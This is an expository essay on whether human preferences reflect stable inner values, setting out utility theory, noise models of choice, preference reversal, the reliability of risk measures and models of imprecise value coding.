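# Are human preferences stable inner values? The evidence from behavioural economics, and models that do without utility

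## What it means to carry a value inside

Economists and many neuroscientists describe people as carrying a value for each option and choosing the option with the highest value. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fact about the mind or only a handy summary of what people do.

Suppose a wine merchant shows a shopper a bottle and asks the most she would pay for it, and she answers $18. She could have arrived at that same answer in two ways. She may already have had a value for the bottle, or settled tastes that determine one, and the question brought it out. Or no such amount may have existed until the merchant asked, and she put one together from what was at hand, such as the last bottle she bought, the others on the shelf and the cash in her purse.

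### Preference and utility

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, shown in choice or in a stated judgement. Liking Rioja more than Chianti is a preference, but simply liking Rioja is not. Economists also mean a ranking that already takes into account everything that matters to the person. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening out but stays in because she has promised to babysit. In everyday speech, we would say she preferred to go out but stayed in anyway, whereas an economist would say she preferred to stay in because of her promise.

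Ordinal utilities are numbers that show only the order of someone's preferences. Hausman imagines Jill listing foods on lined paper, with the ones she prefers on higher lines and ties on the same line. She can make the list if she can rank any two foods (completeness) and her rankings never run in a circle (transitivity). Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is an ordinal utility function, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 50, 51. A banana's greater utility doesn't explain why Jill takes it over an apple, because the higher number means only that she ranks the banana higher.

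Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought of utility as a sensation with an intensity and a duration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity, and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Most economists came to agree.

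A ranking of outcomes is not enough, however, to predict how people choose between gambles. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) shows why with a bad, a medium and a good outcome. Someone can either take the medium outcome for sure or toss a coin for the good or the bad one. If the outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 10 to her, the coin toss averages 5, which is higher than the 2 she would get for sure. If they are worth 0, 8 and 10, the order is the same, but the sure thing is better. Predicting her choice therefore requires knowing how much better the good outcome is than the medium one, and how much worse the bad one is.

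Cardinal utility supplies this, because the differences between its numbers are meaningful. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to construct these numbers from choices. We give the bad outcome a utility of 0 and the good one a utility of 1. We then offer the person a choice between the medium outcome and a gamble on the other two, and vary the chance of winning until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at an 80% chance, the medium outcome has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and she should prefer it to the coin toss, which is worth only 0.5. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps.

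The construction works only for people whose choices meet some further conditions. The most disputed condition is that when two gambles differ in only one prize, the person must prefer the gamble with the prize she prefers. Even then, the numbers are calculated entirely from her choices, without observing anything inside her.

### Consistent choices, utility functions and causes

People who discuss utility tend to conflate three claims: that a person's choices are consistent, that a utility function describes those choices, and that a quantity in her mind causes them.

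Consistency concerns only behaviour. Economists usually express it through the "weak axiom of revealed preference", which descends from work Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Under this axiom, if the shopper takes the Rioja when she could have had the Chianti, she must never take only the Chianti from a shelf that holds both. One can prove that if someone's choices from every set of options obey the axiom, a complete and transitive ranking describes them all, and she acts as if she were picking from the top of it. If the set of options is finite, one can also number the ranking as Jill's lines were numbered.

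The proof does not explain how she chooses. An economist who goes no further has an as-if model, which can be used to predict choices without claiming that its quantities exist in the mind. An inner value is a quantity in the mind or brain that represents how good an option is and that the person uses in choosing. Whether people have inner values is a separate, empirical question.

Vlaev and colleagues note that people who compare tones two at a time can reliably tell apart about 100 levels of loudness. From those comparisons, a researcher can build a loudness scale that predicts which tone in a pair they will call louder. The scale would predict just as well if the listeners only ever compared tones, so its success doesn't show that they carry loudness values inside. Inconsistent choices don't rule out inner values either, since a shopper with a definite inner value for every bottle could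 still choose inconsistently if she sometimes misread those values.

Economists often need only a description of people's choices. Someone who wants to know how a tax will change wine sales needs to predict purchases, and may not care what goes on in the buyers' heads. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists who defend this approach, wrote that "standard economics does not address mental processes". As Vlaev and colleagues point out, psychologists and neuroscientists study the representations and mechanisms that produce choice, so an "as if" description does not answer their question.

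Hausman argues that preferences are states of mind which, together with beliefs, cause choices, and that economics cannot do without them. Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he believes she is dead. His choice does not show that he preferred death to eloping. When Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to close, rose sharply. Explaining the rise requires both what investors believed and their wish for higher returns.

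This seems right, but one can firmly believe that people have preferences and still doubt that they carry inner values. A mental ranking of options could cause a choice without any quantity underlying it, and Hausman himself insists that utility only indicates where an option stands in the ranking.

### What stability requires

Those who believe in inner values usually also take them to be stable, meaning that they do not change with irrelevant numbers, the other options on offer or the way a question is put. Vlaev and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a banana to a sandwich. She should still prefer it when apples, cakes or crisps are also available, because she worked out the worth of each item separately.

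People can have stable values in this sense without always wanting the same thing. Someone who prefers a cheese sandwich to chocolate cake may well want the cake once she has eaten a sandwich. Changes caused by hunger, fullness or new information are compatible with stability, and so are random mistakes.

Economists call one part of this "independence from irrelevant alternatives". Roughly, if a person picks one thing from a large set, she should still pick it after some of the other options are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two apparent counterexamples. A dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes it when there is also an orange. A visitor would stay for tea, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In both cases the available options change what the choice means, because taking the last piece of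 fruit is rude and the visitor learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

If every awkward result were explained this way, no choice could count against the theory. Suppose that Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Hausman observes that one can remove the circle by declaring "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" to be different things. The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting such relabelling by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An experiment on stability is therefore most informative when it changes something that gives nobody a reason to care. Anchors are of interest for this reason. They are numbers shown before a judgement that pull the judgement towards them, such as digits from the participant's own social security number.

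### Asking for a price

Many of these experiments measure prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get or avoid something. Willingness to accept is the least she would take to give up or endure something.

A buyer who is simply asked what she would pay may name a low figure out of habit, as if haggling. The usual remedy is the random-price procedure, which Becker, Degroot and Marschak (1964) introduced in *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method*. The buyer states the most she would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. She buys the item at that price if it is below her figure, and buys nothing if it is above.

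The price a buyer states decides whether she buys, but not what she pays, so her best strategy is to state what the item is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $10 to her but she states $14. If the randomly drawn price is $12, she has to buy at $12 and ends up $2 worse off. If she states $7 instead and the drawn price is $8, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. If she states $10, she buys at every price below $10 and at none above it.

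*DeePay* is a study that tried to predict such prices from recordings of brain activity. Participants had 50 Israeli shekels to spend and priced a series of products. The experimenters then picked one trial at random and carried it out with a random price between 0 and 50. Any trial could count, so participants had reason to take each one seriously.

The procedure also works for sellers. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, participants put a price on a gamble, and a roll of a 100-sided die set a counteroffer between nothing and the gamble's prize. Participants received the counteroffer in cash if it was above their price, and played the gamble if it was below. If a gamble is worth $12 to a participant but she asks for $15, a counteroffer of $14 leaves her playing the gamble when she would rather have the cash.

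The procedure gives people a reason to report their value truthfully, but it doesn't show that they had a value before they were asked. The argument for honesty assumes a buyer who already values the item at $10. A shopper who made up her $18 on the spot, and now accepts it as her limit, has the same reason to state $18 as one who had that value all along. The procedure's main contribution to the dispute is that bluffing becomes a poor explanation if irrelevant numbers still move the prices people state.

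Prices raise a further complication because they are numbers that people have seen before. Magnitude is the size of something, such as an amount of money, the intensity of a pain or a length of time. The value people place on something can fail to track its magnitude. Hsee, Xiao and Rottenstreich, in *When is more better?*, argue that people grow insensitive to magnitude when they judge by feeling instead of calculation, when they see one item at a time, or when they cannot tell whether a given level is good without comparing it with another.

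A magnitude label is an external sign of size, such as a price tag or the number on a banknote. In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Srivastava, Vul and Schrater tie judgements of value to these labels rather than to the magnitudes they represent. They remark that an infant might prefer the drawings on a $1 bill to those on a $100 bill. An adult knows to take the bill with the larger number, and doesn't need an inner sense of how much $100 is to do so.

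### Where comparison comes in

Vlaev and colleagues sorted theories of choice into three families, according to whether people compute values and where comparison enters.

In value-first theories, a person values each option separately and then chooses the one they value most. Examples are expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, often the status quo. In prospect theory, an option's value can depend on the reference point but not on the other options available.

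A middle family of models keeps value scales but also makes choice depend on how the options compare. In regret theory, for example, a person values an outcome and then adjusts that value for the regret she expects to feel over what the other gamble would have paid. In other models of this family, she compares options one attribute at a time, price against price and quality against quality, using a value scale for each attribute and never valuing an option as a whole.

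Comparison-only theories also do without internal scales. Vlaev and colleagues compare the mind, on this view, to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two things but doesn't show what either weighs. Their main example is decision by sampling, in which a person judges an amount by how many remembered amounts it beats.

Vlaev and colleagues lean towards comparison, but they list as an open question what evidence could strictly distinguish comparison with values from comparison without them. Stable choices cannot distinguish the two, because a person who always compares against the same background will choose the same way each time, whether or not they have an inner scale of value. Chater, one of the four authors, still holds the comparison-only view. In the interview *Nicholas Chater On Behavioral Economics* (2026), he told Aiden Singh that people choosing a meal or a car do not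 work out how many units of pleasure it is worth and have no good scale for doing so, though he added that the issue remains controversial.

The present dispute has four main positions, and each explains the shopper's $18 differently. If people have stable values and express them with noise, $18 is her stable value for the bottle, plus or minus some error. If values exist but the brain codes them imprecisely, she has only a rough sense of how good the bottle is and fills it in from what she has seen of wines and prices, so her surroundings affect the answer. If people compare without computing value, she compared the bottle with other bottles and other uses of her money, and $18 is the price at which those comparisons stopped favouring it. And if magnitudes are labels learned from past choices, as Srivastava and colleagues propose, $18 is a number she has seen with similar bottles in similar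 situations, and its worth to her comes from what she chose in those situations.

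## The view that people have stable values and express them with noise

Suppose the shopper comes back a week later and says she would pay at most $16 for the same bottle. Believers in stable inner values say the bottle may have been worth $17 to her all along. They treat her answers like readings from a cheap bathroom scale, which differ slightly each time someone steps on it but don't show that the person has no weight.

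Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) note in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* that when experimenters offer people the same two gambles twice within a short time, it is not unusual for 15 to 30% of the choices to change. Hardly anything that matters to the decision can have changed in between, so a theory of fixed values without noise is false. A theory with noise is much harder to refute, and it is useful only if the noise follows some rules. Errors should be common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. They should also cancel out over many answers, rather than lean in a direction that depends on how the experimenter asks.

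### Where chance can enter

The most common models add noise to the utility of each option. At the moment of choice, the shopper perceives the Rioja's utility plus one random error and the Chianti's utility plus another, and takes whichever bottle comes out higher. Economists call these Fechner models, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. With one convenient assumption about the errors, the chance that she takes the better option follows a logistic rule:

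P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference in utility, in units that reflect the size of the noise. If d is 0, she is equally likely to take either bottle. If d is 0.5, she takes the better one 62% of the time, and if d is 4, she takes it 98% of the time.

Suppose d is 0.5 and she chooses once on Monday and once on Tuesday. The chance that she takes the Rioja and then the Chianti is 0.62 × 0.38, and the chance of the reverse order is the same. Her two choices therefore differ about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a fair coin each day. An observer could easily conclude that she has no preference, although her utilities for the two wines haven't changed.

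Noise can also enter through a person's parameters, the numbers that describe her tastes. For example, if x dollars give her a utility of x^α and α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so she avoids risk. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1963 that people's tastes might fluctuate from moment to moment, making someone bolder at one time and more cautious at another. In these "random preference" models, she always chooses what she prefers at that moment, so she makes no mistakes. Only the range of her tastes and how often each one occurs stay fixed.

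Finally, a person may occasionally choose without regard to her preferences because her attention lapses or she presses the wrong button. Economists call this a tremble. Tremble models, such as the one in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), treat random choices as mistakes that happen with a fixed probability, however much the person prefers one option to another.

These models differ most in what they predict for choices that should be easy. Suppose gamble G pays €20 or 5 cents on a coin toss, and gamble H pays €20 or nothing. G is never worse than H and is sometimes slightly better. If the noise is in people's utilities, they should choose H nearly half the time, but if it is in their tastes, they should never choose H, because everyone prefers 5 cents to nothing, however they feel about risk.

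In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had people answer each problem twice. According to Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 92 people faced 45 pairs of gambles. In the 40 pairs where neither gamble was better in every respect, people changed their answers 18.4% of the time. In the five pairs where one gamble was clearly better, they chose the worse one only 13 times out of 920. Utility noise alone would produce many more of these mistakes, while random preferences alone would produce none. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared combinations of the three kinds of noise. The best fit came from random preferences with an occasional tremble, together with a theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly.

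With more than one kind of noise, a person's most frequent choice can be the opposite of what she usually prefers. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, give the example of a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so 60% of the time it is below 1 and she prefers the sure $5. But she also makes logistic errors. She nearly always takes the gamble when her α is high, because its utility is then much higher than that of the sure $5, and she often takes it by mistake when her α is low, because the two utilities are then close. Overall, she takes the gamble 53% of the time.

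The same mixture of noise can produce well-known anomalies. Most people take $8 for sure over an 80% chance of $10, but they choose the riskier option much more often when the alternatives are a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Bhatia and Loomes show that someone who, on average, maximises her expected winnings can produce this pattern if her weighting of probabilities fluctuates and she also makes errors in responding.

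A defender of stable values can blame noise for some apparent departures from them, but noise also makes those values hard to infer from choices. In *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), economists fit a standard model to the choices of two people, Anne and Bob. The fitted model estimates that Anne is more averse to risk than Bob and less noisy, yet it predicts that she will gamble more than he does once the stakes triple. The usual formulas for utility cause this problem, and the paper recommends others that avoid it.

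Noise doesn't explain everything either. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues presented each person with nine choices between gambles on six occasions, and found systematic cycles, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. They concluded that no account of error could explain these cycles.

### Discovering one's own preferences

If errors come from confusion or inattention, practice should reduce them. The economist Charles Plott made this idea part of his discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. Newcomers to a task act impulsively and shortsightedly. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices become consistent, and eventually they also learn to expect other people to choose sensibly. On this account,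 experiments on first-time participants study people who have not yet discovered their preferences.

In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott grants that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

John List looked for this kind of learning at a sports-card show, and published his results in 2003 as *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* People often hang on to what they own, which economists call the endowment effect. List gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of sports memorabilia, picked at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. Since chance had decided who got which, about half should have wanted to swap. Among dealers, 45% did, compared with only 23% of ordinary visitors. Of the experienced visitors, who made at least six trades a month, 47% swapped, compared with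 7% of the other visitors.

These numbers fit Plott's hypothesis, but people who part with things easily may also be more likely to take up trading. List tested for this and concluded that experience itself contributed significantly. But trading may teach people something narrower than their own preferences, such as the habit of treating goods as stock to resell. Whether it also protects them from anchors is a separate question.

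Laboratory subjects improve with practice too. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, trembles became rarer as subjects gained experience, and their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested whether this happens even without feedback. Their 308 subjects in Britain and Germany chose among seven lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Subjects saw 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries five times each, for a total of 75 decisions. They could also put off a decision, which cost them half a pound or euro if that decision was the one that counted for payment.

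A subject who chooses a different lottery when shown the same menu again may have made a mistake, or she may like the two equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore pooled each subject's five answers to every menu and checked whether a single ranking that allowed ties could explain all of them. It could for 80 subjects (26%), 46 of whom needed at least one tie. Fifty-three subjects (17%) also met the further conditions of expected utility theory.

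The other 74% may still have stable values, because a single slip is enough to fail this standard. When Dohmen and Gerasimou analysed each round of 15 decisions separately, the share of perfectly consistent subjects rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. By then 78.5% were at most one decision away from perfect consistency, which people choosing at random would rarely manage. Subjects also sped up, from about 21 seconds per decision to 8.

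This is good evidence for the noise view, but it does not prove that subjects were discovering values they already had. Someone with no such values could become just as consistent by settling on a simple rule, such as taking the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing. And in the last round, a third of subjects still violated independence from irrelevant alternatives, for example by passing over a lottery they had picked from a larger menu.

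### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Preference reversal is a harder case for the noise view, because the errors seem to lean one way. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first demonstrated it in 1971. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives the example of a 28/36 chance of winning $10 (the P-bet) and a 3/36 chance of winning $100 (the $-bet). On average the two gambles pay about the same, $7.78 and $8.33. When people choose between them, most take the P-bet, but when they price each gamble separately, most put a higher price on the $-bet. With specially designed pairs, more than half of people's answers can reverse this way, according to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*. Few people do the opposite and choose the $-bet while pricing the P-bet higher.

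Plott and his colleague David Grether brought preference reversal to economists' attention in 1979. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga reports their observation that real incentives strengthened the effect, but doubts the measure of reversals on which such conclusions rest.

Noise alone can produce reversals that mostly go one way. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference between the two bets but sometimes errs, at different rates when choosing and when pricing. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the P-bet, 10% of choices are wrong, and 40% of people's prices put the bets in the wrong order. The share who choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6), or 30%, while 12% do the opposite. Reversals lean one way here because most people prefer the P-bet and pricing is the noisier task.

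Careless pricing would also favour the $-bet. Braga compares a 97% chance of £8 with a 31% chance of £32. If someone names a random price for each, anywhere between zero and the prize, the £32 bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected their error model. Braga tried a model with random preferences instead, and found that it can reproduce the tendency for reversals to be more common in one direction, but only if people's tastes follow distributions that are hard to justify. Those distributions also cannot explain why, in some experiments, reversals became equally common in both directions after repetition and feedback.

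O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that most researchers in this field concluded too quickly that people have no stable preferences and construct them as the situation requires. Earlier researchers compared the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who put a higher price on it, and took any difference as evidence against stable preferences. But even if preferences are stable, the two shares should match only if choosing and pricing are equally noisy.

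Suppose a 50% chance of $30 is worth $12 to someone, and she can choose either that gamble or $14. She should take the $14. If her choices are very noisy, she may take it only 65% of the time. If she is asked instead to price the gamble, and her prices are less noisy than her choices, they may be below $14 in 90% of cases. The percentages differ even though the gamble is always worth $12 to her. If her errors are as likely to go up as down, a stable value requires only that both percentages be on the same side of 50%.

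Experimenters rarely have enough answers from one person to check this, so they pool answers from people with different preferences. A share of 60% may then mean that everyone wavers or that six people in ten always choose the same way, a distinction that also matters in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026). O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the same-side rule carries over to groups if people's true values are spread symmetrically around the average and are unrelated to how noisy their choices are. If we assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, the two shares can differ by as much as 50 percentage points without contradicting stable preferences.

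O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people both chose between the options and priced them. The familiar pattern, in which choices favour the safer option more than prices do, appeared in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. Yet even with the strictest of these assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second, and the rest were consistent with stable preferences.

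However, passing this test is weak evidence, because the same-side rule permits half of all possible pairs of shares. The two recent studies allow a more demanding test, because they link each person's choice to her own price. Suppose the average price for a gamble is $25 and one person prices it at $20. Since her price is a noisy reading, her true value probably lies between $20 and $25. If we then offer her $20 or the gamble, she should choose the gamble more often than not. In the data, people in this position took the safer option 55% of the time, when it should have been less than half. People whose prices were above average did behave as predicted.

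O'Donoghue and colleagues then assumed that values and errors are normally distributed, which let them estimate the average value behind people's choices separately from the average value behind their prices. They did this for 84 groups of experiments, each with its own pricing task. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method.

The aggregate and individual results are compatible. Aggregate shares contain too little information to refute stable preferences or to give them much support. The old argument from preference reversal therefore fails, but the more informative individual data suggest that values shift between choosing and pricing.

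The shifts don't follow the expected direction, though. People were more cautious in choosing than in pricing in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the rest. They tended to be more cautious in choosing when the alternative to a sure amount was a gamble with two outcomes, and more cautious in pricing when the gamble had three. Errors that cancel out would not produce this pattern, although noise in how people perceive amounts might. The pattern may also come partly from assuming normal distributions, since the prices people gave were not symmetric around the average.

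If preferences are stable, these data also imply that choices are much noisier than prices, which is a problem for the simple error model. The 30% and 12% in the earlier example depended on prices being noisier. When choices are noisier, the model produces the classic pattern of reversals only if most people truly prefer the $-bet.

### Measuring the same people again

If people have stable values and noisy answers, single choices may flip from one occasion to the next, but a measure that combines many choices should hold steady. Some experiments find this pattern. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, subjects who repeated a choice between options they valued almost equally gave the same answer only 76% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure for measuring each subject's values, the old and new values correlated at 0.92. In *Experience and rationality under risk*,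 subjects repeated 70.8% of their choices between nearly equal options, but their values showed no systematic drift.

Agreement tends to be lower over longer intervals. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, measures of risk preference taken about a week apart correlated at 0.78 for gains and 0.79 for losses, in groups of fewer than 30 people. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, the average correlation between pairs of visits was 0.57 for people without depression and 0.54 for people with it. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* uses 0.8 as the benchmark for a reliable measure.

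Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for reports of how often they do risky things, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. So about three quarters of the differences between people on a typical behavioural task are noise, which makes it hard to infer a person's values from her choices in a laboratory.

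Different measures of risk preference also agree poorly with one another. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, four tasks completed by the same people had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.37. Noise could explain this even if a single attitude to risk lies behind all four tasks, because unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even when they measure the same thing. The highest possible correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.25 for two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25. Correlations of the size found may therefore be as high as the noise allows. Bagaïni and colleagues still doubt that the various measures capture the same thing, and noise is a less convincing explanation for the self-report questions, which are much more reliable.

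Noise also can't explain a large shift in the same direction across people. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, had 18 people gamble on two days. On one day the outcomes added to or subtracted from their wealth, and on the other they multiplied it. With multiplication, a gamble that looks attractive can be ruinous when repeated. If heads raises your wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%, you gain 5% on average from a single toss, but one head and one tail leave you with 90% of what you had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The researchers estimated people's risk aversion on a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 means logarithmic utility. Scores rose by an average of 1.0 from the additive day to the multiplicative one.

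That is strong evidence against a single utility function for money that a person uses across settings, but weaker evidence against stable values, because compounding gives people a good reason to be more careful.

### The inner rational agent

Anyone who defends stable values has to separate a person's values from her errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to how many behavioural economists do this when they give policy advice. When people's choices depend on irrelevant details, these economists ask what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and treat the answer as the true preference.

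Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, summarises the objection and extends it to psychology. He argues that this procedure treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons. Even faultless reasoning might not rank every pair of options. Someone might work out by reasoning that her preferences shouldn't run in a circle, but not whether to prefer an apple to a Mars bar.

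In one of Sugden's examples, people choose a snack to be delivered in a week. Those who are hungry when they choose lean towards the Mars bar, although only their hunger next week should matter. Sugden attributes this to hungry people paying more attention to features that favour the Mars bar, such as energy. To call this an error, we would have to say how much attention each feature deserves. We can't say that all features deserve equal attention, because it is unclear whether health and slimness, for example, are one feature or two. We also can't say that the right amount is whatever leads to a person's true preference, because the economists defined true preference as the result of reasoning correctly.

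Hausman, who had endorsed this way of correcting preferences with qualifications, replied in *On the econ within* (2016) that it need not presuppose a rational agent inside each person. This seems right in simple cases. If the shopper misreads a label and takes home a sweet wine instead of a dry one, we can say that she didn't get what she preferred, and she would agree, without supposing that she has a complete ranking of wines. But this reply helps less with the snacks, because the hungry person hasn't misread anything.

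Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment offers some support for Sugden's doubt that people can rank everything. In every round, 15 to 16% of subjects put off at least one decision, even though violations of the other requirements fell with practice. Twenty subjects put off the choice between the same two lotteries all five times. Those lotteries had the most awkward probabilities and the lowest average payoffs, so these subjects may have wanted to avoid the arithmetic. But some may have had no preference between the two to discover.

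Defenders of the noise view can also reply that they don't need an ideal reasoner. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' model, a person's value for a gamble is the centre of her own answers, and her errors are the scatter around it. This is a good reply when an irrelevant detail only widens the scatter. If the detail moves the centre, as hunger does with the snacks, defenders need something other than the scatter to determine which centre is her true value.

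## The view that values exist but are coded imprecisely

In most models of noise, the shopper has an exact value for the Rioja but makes an error when she states it or acts on it. Another group of researchers places the error earlier, in the rough impressions of prices and qualities from which she estimates how good the bottle is. These early errors can shift her answers in one direction as well as scatter them, so this account may explain biases that later errors can't.

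### Weber's law

The idea comes from the study of perception. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can reliably detect grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can barely tell a 100-gram weight from a 110-gram one needs a difference of about 100 grams when the lighter weight is a kilogram. The law is named after Ernst Weber, who studied such comparisons in the 1830s.

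*Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (Woodford, 2019) reviews an experiment in which people glanced at two arrays of typed Xs and judged which had more. When the first array had 25 Xs, they needed a difference of 3.1 to be right three times in four. With 100 Xs they needed a difference of 11.7, and with 400 they needed 32.3. Weber's law is only approximate here, since a strictly proportional increase would require a difference of about 50 at 400 Xs. Even so, ten extra Xs are much easier to notice among 25 than among 400.

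The law follows if the brain registers sizes on a logarithmic scale, with the same amount of noise everywhere. On such a scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, so how often people confuse two sizes depends on their ratio.

This applies less obviously to prices, which people read as exact numbers. Nobody offered $20 or $22 takes the $20 by mistake. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, accept this, but argue that people also have a rough sense of a number's size, and fall back on it when a problem is too hard to solve at a glance. They cite experiments in which people took longer to say which of two numerals was larger when the numerals were close together on a compressed scale. In another experiment, people estimated product prices, and the spread of their estimates grew in proportion to the price, although they had learned those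 prices as digits.

### From an amount to an estimate

In Khaw and colleagues' model, an amount of money x first produces a noisy signal r in the brain:

r = log x + error

The error averages zero and has standard deviation ν, whatever the amount. Woodford stresses that such a signal is only evidence about the amount, and that the person still has to work out what it implies. Researchers call producing the signal "encoding" and interpreting it "decoding".

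To decode the signal, she combines it with her prior, meaning her expectations about the amounts she is likely to meet. Suppose that on the logarithmic scale these expectations centre on μ with standard deviation σ. Bayesian decoding gives each source of information a weight that depends on its reliability:

estimate of log x = βr + (1 − β)μ, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

If the signal is perfect, ν is 0 and β is 1, so she ignores her expectations. The noisier the signal, the more she relies on them. This reduces her average error, because an unusually high signal is more likely to overstate the amount than to understate it.

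Suppose she expects amounts of around $10, and σ is twice ν, so that β is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Someone offers her $40, and the signal is exactly right. The offer is four times what she expects, but she estimates it at only 4^0.8 times, or about $30. With equally accurate signals, she would estimate $20 as $17.40, $10 as $10 and $5 as $5.70, so amounts above or below $10 seem closer to it than they are. (The full model multiplies all these estimates by one further number, which doesn't affect her choices.)

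### Caution without a curved taste for money

Suppose she must choose between $10 for sure and an even chance of $20 or nothing, which are worth the same on average. If she perceives the $20 as $17.40, the gamble seems worth $8.70 to her, so she will usually choose the sure $10, even though she only wants to make as much money as she can on average. The prize has to reach $23.80 before she picks the gamble half the time. That is 19% more than the prize that would make the options equal on average, and the percentage is the same however small the stakes. If the sure amount is $1, the prize has to reach $2.38.

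Economists usually explain such caution by a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows, but Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 why this doesn't work for small gambles. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a few dollars, so someone with such a curve would care very little about small risks. A curve bent enough to explain why someone turns down a slightly favourable small bet also implies that she would turn down extremely favourable bets with moderately large possible losses.

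The person in the example chooses as if she had a utility of x^0.8 for whatever she wins. In Khaw and colleagues' model, the 0.8 depends on how noisy her signals are and how widely the amounts she expects are spread, not on her tastes. It would change if either the noise or the spread did.

The model also explains why people often gamble to avoid losses. If someone must choose between losing $10 for sure and an even chance of losing $20, she again underestimates the $20, which now makes the gamble look better.

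Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. According to the model, how often a student gambles should depend only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The data came close to this. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve based on the ratio did better than separate curves for each sure amount, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The model also fitted better than standard models that combine a curved utility function with late noise.

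The main exception was the largest sure amount, where students gambled less than the model predicted. Other researchers have found that people grow more cautious when real stakes rise to hundreds of dollars. Khaw and colleagues allow that ordinary diminishing utility may matter for sums of that size.

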